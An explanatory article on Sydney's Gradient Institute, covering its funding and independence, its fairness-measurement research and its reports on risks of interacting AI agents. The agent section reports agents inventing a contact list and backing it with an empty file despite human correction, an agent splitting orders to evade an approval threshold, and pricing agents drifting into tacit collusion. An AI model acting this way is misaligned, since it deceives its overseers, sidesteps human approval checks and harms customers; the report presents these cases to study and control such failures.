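# The Gradient Institute: fairness research, AI safety reports and government advice from Sydney

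## What is the Gradient Institute, and who founded and funds it?

The Gradient Institute is a small nonprofit research organisation in Sydney that studies how artificial intelligence can go wrong and advises governments, companies and charities on using it safely. The institute, legally Gradient Institute Ltd, is a registered charity with its office in the Merewether Building at the University of Sydney. Its *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit* lists ten staff, who do research, teach and give advice, some of it for a fee. In 2025 its staff ran 45 education sessions, advised 15 startups and sat on 12 advisory boards and working groups, according to its *2025 Impact Report*.

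Most of the institute's current work concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that can do many kinds of task. Much of it concerns AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat.

The institute's largest federal client is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR), with which it deals constantly. The National AI Centre, part of DISR, publishes AI guidance for Australian organisations. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the Gradient Institute, is the federal body for AI safety. The government announced it in November 2025, with A$30 million over four years.

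### The launch and the founders

Three organisations announced the institute in December 2018: Insurance Australia Group (IAG), the country's largest general insurer; Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO; and the University of Sydney. Their stated aim, according to Open Forum's *New Australian institute to explore ethical Artificial Intelligence*, was a "world where all systems behave ethically". They wanted the institute to do research, help organisations in finance, education, justice, health and social services design ethical AI systems, propose policies based on its findings, inform the public and train people. They also promised open-source tools that any business or government could adapt. The institute was established as a company in February 2019.

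Bill Simpson-Young, the first and so far only chief executive, explained the reasoning at the launch. Machine learning systems learn from data about the past, so one trained on old hiring decisions will tend to mark down the groups that employers used to pass over. He proposed building ethical aims into the software so that it would not simply repeat the old pattern. Within days, a reader commenting under the Open Forum article doubted this, arguing that whoever writes the ethics has biases too and that officials may rely too heavily on an "ethical" machine.

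Julie Batch, then IAG's chief customer officer, said the company hoped to be an early adopter of the institute's techniques. IAG was already using AI to calculate customers' premiums, according to iTnews' *IAG teams up with Data61, USyd over AI ethics institute*. Batch also stressed that the institute was independent.

Simpson-Young came from Data61. Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young* traces his career back to his work as a software engineer and research assistant on C4.5, a program that learns decision trees from examples and was one of the first machine-learning tools used commercially. He later led research and development at Canon and Unisys, then joined the executive team of NICTA, the national information-technology research centre that became part of Data61. As Data61's director of engineering and design, he ran a team of 100 that was working on "ethically-aware" machine learning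 before the institute existed.

Tiberio Caetano, the institute's chief scientist, began in theoretical physics, took a doctorate in computer science and spent ten years at NICTA as a researcher and research manager. He then co-founded Ambiata, a company whose algorithms made personalised decisions about prices, credit scores and advertisements for banks, insurers, retailers and telecommunications firms. The older of two Gradient Institute biographies titled *Tiberio Caetano* dates Ambiata's founding to 2013, and the newer one says IAG bought the company in 2014. When the institute launched in 2018, Caetano was Ambiata's chief scientist, and the company was a wholly owned subsidiary of IAG, the institute's lead partner.

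The foundation members today are IAG and the University of Sydney. Data61 is not a foundation member, though the institute still counts it as a research collaborator.

### From ethical software to informed decisions

In 2018 the founders wanted to improve AI systems. The institute's current theory of change, set out in its 2025 report, is mainly about the people who decide how to use those systems. The institute believes the gap between what AI can do and what these decision-makers understand of it is widening, while competition and political pressure push them to decide quickly. It tries to narrow the gap by doing its own research, explaining other people's, and teaching. It also presses for rules and organisational arrangements that require decision-makers to consider the science or reward them for doing so. Better understanding and better arrangements should then lead to decisions that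 bring society the benefits of AI without disproportionate risk.

Evidence from the institute's own circle suggests some caution about how much understanding achieves. IAG, writing as a sponsor of the 2022 Responsible AI Index, a report on how Australian businesses handle AI, concluded that many businesses already understood the principles and had good intentions, but that their actions lagged behind. This does not refute the theory, because knowing the principles of responsible AI differs from knowing what a model can do, but it is a reason to put more weight on the rules and incentives than on the teaching.

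The 2025 report gives clear understanding as the founders' purpose in setting up the institute in 2019. This simplifies the history a little, since the phrase at the time was "ethical AI". The institute's turn towards AI safety became visible in July 2023, when it began to press the federal government for a national AI safety body. The following year Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave it $20,000 towards a conference. Open Philanthropy's *Gradient Institute Australian AI Safety Forum* still describes the institute as a nonprofit that aims to build ethics, accountability and transparency into AI systems, but lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The institute has also received a donation from Cadent, an ethical technology studio, for research on detecting and preventing manipulative behaviour in large AI models.

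By 2025 most of the institute's research was of this newer kind. Staff worked on the risks of interacting agents, on detecting models' abilities before they appear in use, and on measuring models' skill at cyberattack and defence. The project closest to the institute's founding subject was a collaboration on socially responsible insurance with the Australian National University, the University of Sydney and IAG, under an Australian Research Council grant.

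### The money

The 2025 report lists funders but not amounts. Totals are in the annual returns that the charity files with the national regulator. CivicGraph's *Accountability Brief* (2026), which republishes public records, includes four years of these returns.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Revenue from government | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A$2.5m | A$2.0m | A$519,000 | A$447,000 | 8 |
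| 2021 | A$2.2m | A$1.9m | A$333,000 | A$411,000 | 7 |
| 2022 | A$2.4m | A$2.0m | A$342,000 | A$269,000 | 9 |
| 2023 | A$2.0m | A$2.0m | −A$10,000 | A$230,000 | 7 |

Government money made up a little under a fifth of the institute's revenue in 2020 and 2021, and roughly a ninth in 2022 and 2023. CivicGraph's *GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD* lists A$15,000 in donations for 2023, less than one per cent of revenue. The remaining A$1.75 million or so, nearly nine-tenths of that year's revenue, presumably came mostly from IAG's support, philanthropic grants and fees from companies. The published figures do not break this down, so it is unclear whether one private funder dominates.

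Federal business has grown considerably since. Stoago's *What does GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD do for the Australian Government?*, which compiles procurement records, gives a total of 19 contracts worth A$1.7 million since 2020, but its yearly figures add up to 21 contracts worth A$1.8 million. Both totals probably count one A$163,000 training contract with DISR twice, because CivicGraph lists the same contract number twice with the same start date. Federal agencies signed contracts worth A$220,000 with the institute in 2023, A$389,000 in 2024 and A$710,000 in 2025 (about A$550,000 without the apparent duplicate). If the institute's income has stayed near A$2 million, the 2025 contracts would equal between about a quarter and just over a third of a year's revenue. This estimate is rough because some contracts run across two financial years.

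The Department of Industry, Science and Resources accounts for over half the value of the institute's federal contracts. It commissioned the institute's 2025 report on AI agents, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems*, and paid A$270,000 for the 2026 successor. The next largest client is the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, with five contracts worth A$484,000. The Department of Defence has five worth A$194,000. The contracts with these two agencies that Stoago describes are mainly for training. The Gradient Institute homepage lists the Reserve Bank, the Commonwealth Bank, Telstra and the Monetary Authority of Singapore among its clients and partners, but neither of these agencies. Two-thirds of the federal contracts came through limited tender, in which an agency approaches suppliers of its choice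 instead of advertising the work.

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, has funded responsible-AI training for charities, which ended in 2025, and a public AI literacy initiative that began in January 2026.

### How independent is it?

The institute sells no AI products and has no shareholders, so it lacks two common reasons to bias its findings. Its remaining reasons come from its funders. One of them, IAG, uses AI to handle claims, to rank fraud alerts and to adjust its quote pages and their default options to each visitor, partly, in its own words, to support "IAG's growth". The institute might therefore have to criticise IAG's systems. The institute's own website carries IAG's statement about these uses, in which IAG reports "no significant complaints" about a model that predicts which damaged cars are write-offs.

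Google's case is more indirect. Its foundation, Google.org, paid for the charity programme that produced governance templates, and some of these became the basis of templates that the government's National AI Centre now offers to every Australian business. Nothing suggests that Google shaped their content.

The institute has several ties to government. It spent more than two years urging ministers and officials to create a national AI safety body. After they agreed, DISR paid the institute for the 2026 agent report, which GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes as the new body's first publication. Simpson-Young also sits on the New South Wales Government's AI Review Committee and, according to his biography, on the federal government's interim AI expert group. An organisation in this position has good access to officials and knows how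 they think, but it also has something to lose by embarrassing them.

In 2026 Stone & Chalk, an Australian startup hub, launched the Buy Australian AI Partnership to help local AI companies win large customers. Its principal sponsor is the National AI Centre, and its founding enterprise partners are ANZ, the Commonwealth Bank, NAB, Westpac and the payments company Cuscal. In his release *Buy Australian AI Partnership to boost homegrown AI adoption*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible, put the annual purchasing of the financial institutions involved at more than A$22 billion. Selected companies take an eight-week course on responsible AI, regulation and how big firms buy technology.

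The Gradient Institute is a delivery partner, and the partners describe its job differently. According to Charlton, it will help participating organisations "assess and adopt AI solutions with confidence", which sounds like work for the buyers. Stone & Chalk's *Australian AI Procurement Partnership* says it will help the AI companies strengthen the evidence and practices that build trust, which is work for the sellers. It matters whether one or both descriptions are right, because someone who coaches a seller on its evidence is badly placed to judge that evidence for a buyer. In Gradient Institute's *Gradient partnering in the Buy Australian AI Partnership*, Simpson-Young's reason for joining is that Australians will benefit from AI only with "a thriving local AI industry" that works safely and responsibly. That position is reasonable, but it is also a stake in the industry's success, which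 an organisation that only studied AI would not have. Neither his announcement nor Charlton's mentions a fee.

The institute responds to doubts about its independence by saying "we answer only to our mission, not to commercial or political interests". In the 2025 report, Simpson-Young adds that it deliberately keeps its distance from lobbying and from the industry's competing interests. But the same report lists among the year's successes a long campaign of submissions and meetings for a new government body. The campaign was open and for a public purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about lobbying.

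None of this is evidence that a funder has ever changed a finding. The institute supports its claim of independence with its legal status as a charity, a list of funders and its own assurance. The claim would be much easier to check if the institute published the amounts it receives and the terms on which a sponsor may see, delay or refuse a report.

### Forums, training and public events

The institute helps to organise the Australian AI Safety Forum, its best-known public event. The first forum took place at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 November 2024. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* lists Caetano and Liam Carroll, a researcher at the institute, on the organising committee, alongside people from other organisations. A deputy secretary of DISR opened the forum, and the speakers included the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and the philosopher Seth Lazar. The programme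 followed the interim version of what is now the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

The second forum, on 7 and 8 July 2026, was about three times as large, with 329 participants and 79 speakers according to Gradient Institute's *Research & Publications*. DISR, which had opened the first forum, sponsored the second for A$75,000. The organisers invited people with no technical background, and some of the audience came from outside the field. One, a software engineer who uses AI at work, wrote in *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum* (2026) that they left with a clearer idea of the main problems AI safety researchers discuss.

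The training for charities was smaller and more hands-on. Eight webinars drew more than 350 people from over 140 not-for-profits, according to the 2025 report. An earlier account, Gradient Institute (2025), gives 138 organisations across Australia and New Zealand for the whole programme. Staff also made three online courses and worked closely with three charities to test the governance templates before releasing them. The charities that got individual advice seem to have gained the most, since the institute singles them out among those that had already begun to change how they work. It doesn't say how many had begun to do so.

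NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, comes to Sydney in December 2026, and the institute has arranged two public events around it. At one, Caetano will interview Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer, about AI systems that build other AI systems and what it would take to trust a claim that the resulting systems are safe. The other, with the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, covers how researchers test the most advanced models and try to make them misbehave. Some staff will be at the conference from 6 to 12 December, and the institute is using the week to look for collaborators and funders for three new programmes.

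## How has it tried to measure and reduce unfairness in machine learning?

The institute's founders wanted to build ethical aims into software, which requires expressing those aims as a number the software can optimise. Such a number is easy to get for yes-or-no decisions. If a bank's model approves or rejects loans, anyone with the records can compare the share of eligible men it approved with the share of eligible women. Fairness is harder to measure for prices and scores. An insurance premium can take thousands of values, and few customers pay exactly the same amount, so there are too few people at any one price to compare groups this way.

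*Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) deals with fairness in regression, which means predicting a number, such as a premium, rather than a category. Earlier researchers had often compared only group averages, but two groups can have the same average premium while one group's premiums are much more scattered, so that more of its members are badly overcharged. The three researchers, all at the institute, wanted a measure that would detect this and work on any model.

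### Three definitions of fairness

They began with three existing group fairness conditions, which set statistical limits on how predictions or errors may differ between groups. Below, S is the model's score, Y is the true outcome, and A is a sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and | means "given".

- Independence, S ⊥ A: the scores have the same distribution in every group.
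- Separation, S ⊥ A | Y: among people with the same true outcome, the scores have the same distribution in every group.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | S: among people with the same score, the true outcomes have the same distribution in every group.

Suppose a car insurer predicts what each driver's claims will cost. Independence requires the same spread of predictions for young and old drivers, even if young drivers crash more. Separation requires that drivers whose claims ended up costing the same received similar predictions, whatever their age. Sufficiency requires that young and old drivers with the same predicted cost, say A$500, have the same spread of actual costs. When groups differ in cost, an accurate model will usually violate independence.

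### Guessing the group from the score

Checking independence directly would mean estimating the whole distribution of scores in each group, which is difficult when scores are continuous. Steinberg and his co-authors used Bayes' theorem to turn the problem around. They measured how much a person's score gives away about the person's group. Since the group is a category, this is an ordinary classification task:

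1. Collect the score and the sensitive attribute of each person. The model that produced the scores can be a black box, or even a human being.
2. Train a second model, a classifier, to estimate ρ(a|s), the probability that someone with score s belongs to group a.
3. For each person, divide the probability that the classifier gave to their actual group by that group's share of the population, and take the logarithm. The average over everyone estimates the mutual information I[S;A], the amount that the score reveals about the group.
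4. Divide by the entropy H[A], which is how uncertain the group was before anyone saw the score.

In symbols, the measure is the average of log(ρ(a|s)/P(a)), divided by H[A]. A value of 0 means the scores contain no information about the group, which is perfectly fair by this criterion, and 1 means they identify the group completely.

If two groups are the same size and a classifier is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, the 80% of people it classifies correctly each contribute log(0.8/0.5), or 0.470. The other 20% each contribute log(0.2/0.5), or −0.916, so the average is 0.193. Dividing this by the entropy of two equal groups, which is log 2, or 0.693, gives a measure of about 0.28.

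Testing for separation or sufficiency requires comparing two classifiers that predict the group. For separation, one classifier uses only the true outcome and the other uses both the outcome and the score. If adding the score improves the prediction, the score carries information about the group that the outcome doesn't explain. For sufficiency, the first classifier uses only the score, and the test is whether adding the outcome improves the prediction.

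The same paper also has a simpler version, which averages the ratio between the two groups' probabilities instead of taking logarithms. A value of 1 means fair. Steinberg and colleagues preferred the mutual-information version because the simpler one has no natural maximum, is awkward to use with more than two groups, and can be dominated by one person with an extreme probability.

They tried both on 1,000 simulated people, with true outcomes spread evenly between −10 and 10. In the case they called "target mean", the true outcomes of the two groups differed but the scores ignored the difference, as if an insurer charged both groups the same although one cost more. The scores passed independence, at about 0, but badly failed separation, at 0.841, and sufficiency, at 0.898. So the same predictions can be almost perfectly fair or almost as unfair as possible, depending on the definition, and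 no one can choose between the definitions by mathematics alone.

In another case, both groups had the same average score but different spreads. Separation was 0.324, so the measure detected the kind of unfairness that comparing averages misses.

### Adding fairness to the training

A second paper, *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (Steinberg, Reid and colleagues, 2020), used the measure to reduce unfairness during training. Ordinary training looks for the settings that minimise prediction error, usually with a small penalty on large weights. The paper added a further penalty, γ times the unfairness, where the designer chooses γ to set how much accuracy to give up. Training then favours scores that are close to the true values but reveal little about group membership.

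Every small adjustment to the model changes its scores, so the classifier that guesses the group has to be retrained each time. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, also learns in many small steps, so using it would mean running one slow search inside another. The team instead used a least-squares classifier, whose best weights can be calculated directly with a formula. Filling in the formula takes one pass through the data, so the work grows in proportion to the number of people. The rival penalties that Berk and colleagues proposed in 2017 compare people in pairs, so the work grows with the square of that number.

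The first test used records of violent crime in 1,994 American communities, with 128 census features for each. The sensitive attribute was whether more than half of a community's residents identified as Black. A quadratic version of the classifier, which can follow simple curves, lost the least accuracy for each gain in independence or separation. One of the Berk penalties came close at some settings but never fully satisfied either criterion.

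The faster linear version failed on the crime data because a linear classifier misses curved relationships between score, outcome and race, so it wrongly estimated the quantity that training was meant to reduce. The linear version mostly worked on the law-school data, where the task was to predict the grades of 5,000 students.

Steinberg and colleagues left the sufficiency results out of this comparison because the ordinary models already satisfied that criterion. Their evidence that the penalty can reduce unfairness on real data therefore covers two of the three criteria. In the first paper, they had also found drawbacks when they raised one of the Berk penalties step by step on the crime data. Separation improved, but prediction error grew, and the model no longer nearly satisfied sufficiency, as the accurate model had. Part of the improvement came from pulling every prediction towards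 the average, which makes groups look more alike because the model distinguishes less well between individuals.

### How the measure has held up

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) report in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks* that Dalex, an open-source Python package for examining models, uses the same ratio approach. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets and checked whether different measures of the same kind of fairness ranked the models alike. On law-school data, the rankings from the institute's independence measure closely matched those from three other measures, with an average rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On medical insurance costs, the average was only about 0.36.

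Disagreement between measures doesn't show which one is wrong. A year later, the same three researchers reported a more worrying result in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025). They kept the institute's ratio measure and changed only the classifier inside it. Replacing logistic regression with a version that can draw curved boundaries (a polynomial kernel) changed which models looked fair. For independence, the rank correlations between the two versions of the measure were 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 on the three datasets, none statistically distinguishable from zero. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.04, −0.65 and 0.23 for the same comparison, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but neither set shows agreement.

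They traced part of the problem to extreme probabilities. If the classifier's confidence in one person's group rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, that person's ratio jumps from 999 to 9,999. For one model on the crime data, 112 communities had probabilities above 0.999, and the independence score was 79.78, far from the fair value of 1. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 lowered the score to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 lowered it to 0.94. The choice of cap, which few readers of an audit would ask about, was enough to make a very unfair model appear fair.

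This criticism is serious, but it has limits. Almajed and colleagues also made 40 artificial datasets for which they could calculate the true independence value. Logistic regression, the institute's choice, correlated closely with the true values (0.96 to 1.00), while the polynomial version's correlation fell to −0.21 when the groups were far apart. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the polynomial version being a bad substitute. They also tested the ratio version, not the mutual-information version that the institute preferred. The mutual-information version uses logarithms, which soften the problem. For a correct guess with two equal groups, the same jump from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds less than 0.001 to that person's contribution, though a confident wrong guess still counts heavily.

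The institute's researchers had warned in 2020 that the classifier must be flexible enough and well calibrated, meaning that guesses it makes with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They also admitted that when it guesses badly, it is hard to know whether the scores are fair or the classifier is poor. On the crime data, their own linear version guessed badly because it was a poor classifier.

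For independence, this makes a high mutual-information value more trustworthy than a low one. If a classifier can guess which group people belong to from their scores alone, without having seen those people before, the scores must contain that information. A better classifier might succeed where a weaker one fails. A company that wanted a low value could therefore choose a weak classifier, so an auditor should decide in advance which classifiers to use and try more than one.

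### The simulated energy retailer

The institute's best-known fairness work for a general audience again concerns yes-or-no decisions. In *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions*, a technical paper for the Australian Human Rights Commission, Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2020) simulated an electricity retailer that uses AI to pick profitable customers and gives those it picks a competitively priced contract. The Consumer Policy Research Centre, the consumer group CHOICE and CSIRO's Data61 were partners. The institute ran the simulations and wrote the technical content, according to Gradient Institute's *Australian Human Rights Commission*.

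The team invented the customers, usually 10,000 at a time, partly for privacy and partly because real data tends to contain several biases at once. With invented data, they could add one cause of bias and watch its effect. They checked how often the model selected each group, how often it selected the truly profitable members of each group, and how often the people it selected turned out to be profitable. These checks belong to the same three families as independence, separation and sufficiency.

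| Cause of the bias | Group affected | Selected, compared with others | Suitable people selected, compared with others | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference in income | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | 25% less, then 2% less | 4% less, then 5% more | Lower the group's threshold |
| Outdated records | Women | 16% less, then 1% less | 13% less, then equal | Retrain on current data |
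| Prejudice in the records | South-east Asian Australians | 10% less, then 1% less | 1% less, then equal | Remove the prejudice |
| Too few examples | People under 25 | 23% more | 9% less | Add 900 records |
| Age hidden from the model | People under 25 | 18% less, then 5% more | 9% less, then 6% more | Put age back |

In the first case, the model selected Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people less often because they have lower incomes on average, and it correctly found that lower incomes meant lower profits. Neither the data nor the model was at fault. Lowering the threshold for this group nearly closed the gap in selection. But the group's selected customers, who had been profitable 8% less often than others, were now profitable 23% less often, and the model's accuracy for the group fell from 87% to 79%. Some of the new customers would be unable to pay, and Lattimore and colleagues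 expected that the company would have to cancel their debts. Otherwise, the lower threshold could harm some of the people it was meant to help.

Deleting the sensitive attribute, as many companies do to avoid discrimination, did not prevent it in the simulation. When the team deleted sex from the outdated records, the model gave lower scores to people who visited websites popular with women, and suitable women were still 8% less likely to be selected than suitable men. Replacing the old records with current data solved the problem and raised the accuracy for women from 88% to 93% without lowering it for men, although a real company may not have enough recent data to do this.

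In the age example, removing age from the data caused the unfairness. Income was a good guide to whether older customers would be profitable but a poor one for younger customers, so a model that couldn't distinguish the two groups applied the wrong standard to the younger one. Overall accuracy rose from 88% to 90% when the team put age back. In the case with too few examples, the extra records raised accuracy for young people from 87% to 90%, but this required collecting more personal information about them.

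The case of prejudiced records is the most troubling for anyone who relies on fairness measures. Call-centre staff are less willing to give south-east Asian Australians extra time to pay. These customers build up late fees and look unprofitable in the records, although they are no worse at paying than anyone else, so the model learns to avoid them. Two of the three checks showed a gap of only 1%, because they assume the company's records are correct. Separation and sufficiency have the same weakness in the regression papers, since both depend on Y. The selection rate did show a 10% gap, but a real difference in income could also produce such a gap.

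When the paper came out, Simpson-Young said the "good news" was that organisations can identify algorithmic biases and take steps to address them (CSIRO, 2020). That is true for most of the five cases, but for prejudiced records it is true only if someone looks beyond the data, for example by comparing how staff answer similar requests from different customers. The simulation can't show how common any of these biases are in real companies, because the team chose how strong to make each one. It is useful because it shows that similar gaps can have different causes, and that the wrong remedy can leave a gap in place or create one.

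### When an insurer should ignore a good predictor

Insurers routinely treat people differently according to risk, and Australian law allows them to rely on statistics about some protected groups in certain circumstances. Caetano and three fellows of the institute, Chris Dolman, Seth Lazar and Dimitri Semenovich, asked which rating factors, or facts about a customer, an insurer should use to set the price.

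Gradient Institute's *Ethics of insurance pricing* argues that an insurer may have good reason to refuse a rating factor even if it is lawful and helps to predict risk. Insurers usually decide by rules of thumb, such as whether competitors use the factor or customers would expect it. The four authors looked for the underlying principles. They drew on theories of fair procedure and fair distribution to divide risk into types, then developed criteria for judging a rating factor based on those types. Two of them, Dolman and Semenovich, had worked on the subject before the institute opened. *Fairness and Risk*, a later paper on the ethics of premiums, credits them with an early attempt, in 2018, to bring group fairness into the subject.

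Actuaries Digital's *Virtual Summit Shorts* (2021) describes a similar way of sorting the reasons, which Fei Huang presented from joint work with fellow actuary Jed Frees. Some of the reasons are social, such as preferring factors that customers can control or that cause claims. Others are economic, and these lead to the strongest objection.

Suppose two equally large groups of customers cost an insurer A$400 and A$800 a year on average. If it refuses to use the factor that distinguishes them, it has to charge everyone about A$600. A competitor that uses the factor can offer the cheaper group A$450. Those customers leave, and the first insurer must charge the remaining ones A$800, so it has lost half its customers without saving anyone money. Economists call this adverse selection. The refusal is also open to a moral objection, because until they left, the low-risk customers were paying A$200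 extra for other people's risks, and some of them may have been poorer than the people they were subsidising.

The economic objection is strong against one insurer acting alone but much weaker against a law that binds all insurers, because no competitor could then use the factor to attract the lower-risk customers. Some low-risk people might still buy less insurance. The moral objection applies in both cases, and the answer to it depends on the factor. Charging a driver more for speeding is easier to justify than charging more for an inherited illness, even if both predict claims equally well. The institute has continued this work in its joint project with IAG on socially responsible insurance. If the economic objection is right, though, the argument is most usefully addressed to legislators, who can bind every insurer.

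## What do its reports say about the risks of interacting AI agents?

The institute's fairness research examined one model at a time. Two of the researchers behind it, Alistair Reid and Simon O'Callaghan, went on to lead its work on AI agents, and they argue that examining agents one at a time is not enough. A multi-agent system, in which two or more agents can affect what each other knows or does, can fail even if every agent passes its own tests. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". The report is written for organisations that might link agents across departments. For example, a human-resources agent handling a new employee could ask one agent to set up computer access and another to arrange pay.

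### Six ways for a group of agents to fail

Reid and his co-authors described six failure modes, or specific ways in which such a system can fail, and invented a case for each.

The first risk is a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent makes an error and the next agents act on it. For example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent orders material for 105,000, the planning agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. A person might have questioned the figure, but none of the agents checks it, and the company has committed millions before a manager notices.

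Communication can also fail when every message is true. After a power cut, an engineering agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail, although it can't yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

In both monoculture collapse and conformity bias, agents agree with one another, and their agreement can be mistaken for evidence that they are right. In a monoculture, agents share blind spots because they run on the same model or similar ones. For example, five fraud-detection agents built on one model might all miss the same new scam, and the system would report high confidence because all five agree. Conformity bias arises during a discussion, because language models tend to be too agreeable and each agent that agrees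 adds to the pressure on the rest. If one agent on a panel planning a product launch argues early for social media, the others might go along with it and drop trade shows from the plan.

Suppose three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent, and its wrong answers look reliable because the vote is unanimous.

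"Deficient theory of mind" means that an agent fails to account for what other agents know or will do. The term comes from psychology, but here it doesn't imply that agents think as people do. In an example of this failure, a retailer's sales agent predicts that demand for old game consoles will rise by 300%. The inventory agent orders enough stock to meet that demand at current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%, so sales collapse just as the consoles arrive.

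In the last case, mixed motives, the agents pursue their own targets at the company's expense. One agent's target is never to run out of stock, and the other's is to avoid tying up cash in unsold goods. The second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

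### Can anyone trust the tests?

Reid and his co-authors put most weight on the validity of tests, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure and whether its results hold where the system will actually run. For example, if coordination were measured by counting the messages in which agents agree, a group with severe conformity bias would score highly. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources misdescribes this idea when it says on its page about the report that the six failure modes "result from a lack of validity". Validity is a property of the test, so a bad test can hide the forecasting agent's trouble with bar charts but doesn't cause it.

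The suggested tests differ by failure mode. For conformity bias, a tester shows an agent made-up answers attributed to its peers and counts how often it gives up a correct answer. For theory of mind, each agent writes down what it expects the others to do, and the tester compares these predictions with what the others do. For cascading failures, the tester plants the false figure of 105,000 in an isolated copy of the system and adds up the cost of everything that follows.

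Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, so that the possible harm grows only as the evidence does:

1. Simulation: the agents face simplified problems in a virtual environment. Testers repeat each run, because agents can behave differently from the same starting point.
2. Sandbox: the agents work under realistic conditions but can't affect anything outside.
3. Pilot: the organisation uses the system for real on a small scale, with extra human supervision.
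4. Full deployment: the organisation keeps monitoring for known failures and looks for new ones.

If the results of two stages disagree, the organisation should find out why before going further. According to the report, the pilot's extra supervisors may hide coordination problems that appear only when they leave.

The advice on turning simulation results into forecasts is less convincing. The report advises organisations to multiply the failure rate they see in simulation by a safety factor, using a larger factor for complex settings. With a factor of five, a 2% failure rate becomes an estimate of 10%. But it gives no method for choosing the factor, and a failure that never occurs in simulation still has an estimated rate of zero, whatever the factor. Its better answer to rare failures is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke them, for example by cutting a communication channel or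 adding a faulty agent.

The 2025 report covers only agents that a single organisation controls. It assesses how likely failures are, but not how severe they would be or how to treat them, because those depend on the deployment. A company could use it to learn that its agents often misunderstand each other, but still not know whether to switch them off. The report does offer one general principle, which is to control what an agent can do instead of trying to perfect its reasoning. For instance, a company might require human approval before any agent transfers money.

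### From an empty field to a wrong flight

The follow-up, released in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, covers both remedies and agents that belong to different organisations, which the earlier report omitted.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes each failure as a chain in which a risk factor can lead to a failure mode, and the failure mode to a consequence. A risk factor is a condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. Prevention controls act before the failure, and recovery controls detect it and limit the damage. Other controls, such as logs and agent identities, support both kinds, and regular checks show whether the controls work.

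In their travel-booking example, a contractor asks the company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference next week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes this on to a booking agent in a plain-English sentence that is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually the case, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The risk factor is the free-form message, the failure mode is miscommunication, and the consequence is a useless, expensive ticket.

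The remedy is a form that the chatbot has to fill in, with fields for departure airport and cabin class. If the fields are empty, the booking agent stops and asks the chatbot to get the answers from the contractor. Reid and his co-authors rank such structured handoffs among the most effective technical measures available. But a form can catch a missing answer much more easily than a wrong one. If the chatbot had entered a guess for the airport, the booking would have gone through.

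### Who can act?

The 2026 report sorts deployments into three governance tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The tier determines who can fix a problem.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can apply any remedy itself. The report's example of a failure at this tier is a real incident from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a name that suggested it held the list, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. One remedy is to label every shared file with its creator and the evidence behind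 it.

In federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. Suppose each seller's agent sets prices to maximise profit. Each agent learns that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so prices climb well above the competitive level without any agreement. No seller has much reason to stop this, because sellers profit at their customers' expense. The marketplace has to act, for example by watching prices across all sellers and suspending agents whose prices rise together. Older pricing software has already had this effect. The report cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

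In open environments, such as the public web, no one sets the rules for everyone. One agent can register under many identities that praise each other, so another agent checking its reputation finds what look like many satisfied customers. Tying each identity to a verified person or organisation would remedy this by showing that they all have the same owner. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. This shows how easily people can create extra identities, though it doesn't prove that anyone was faking a reputation.

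An organisation in the open tier can limit its own agent's tools and treat every unfamiliar agent as untrustworthy, but it can't create an identity system that others will accept. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates. They know of no equivalent for agents and think building one may take a standards body with government funding.

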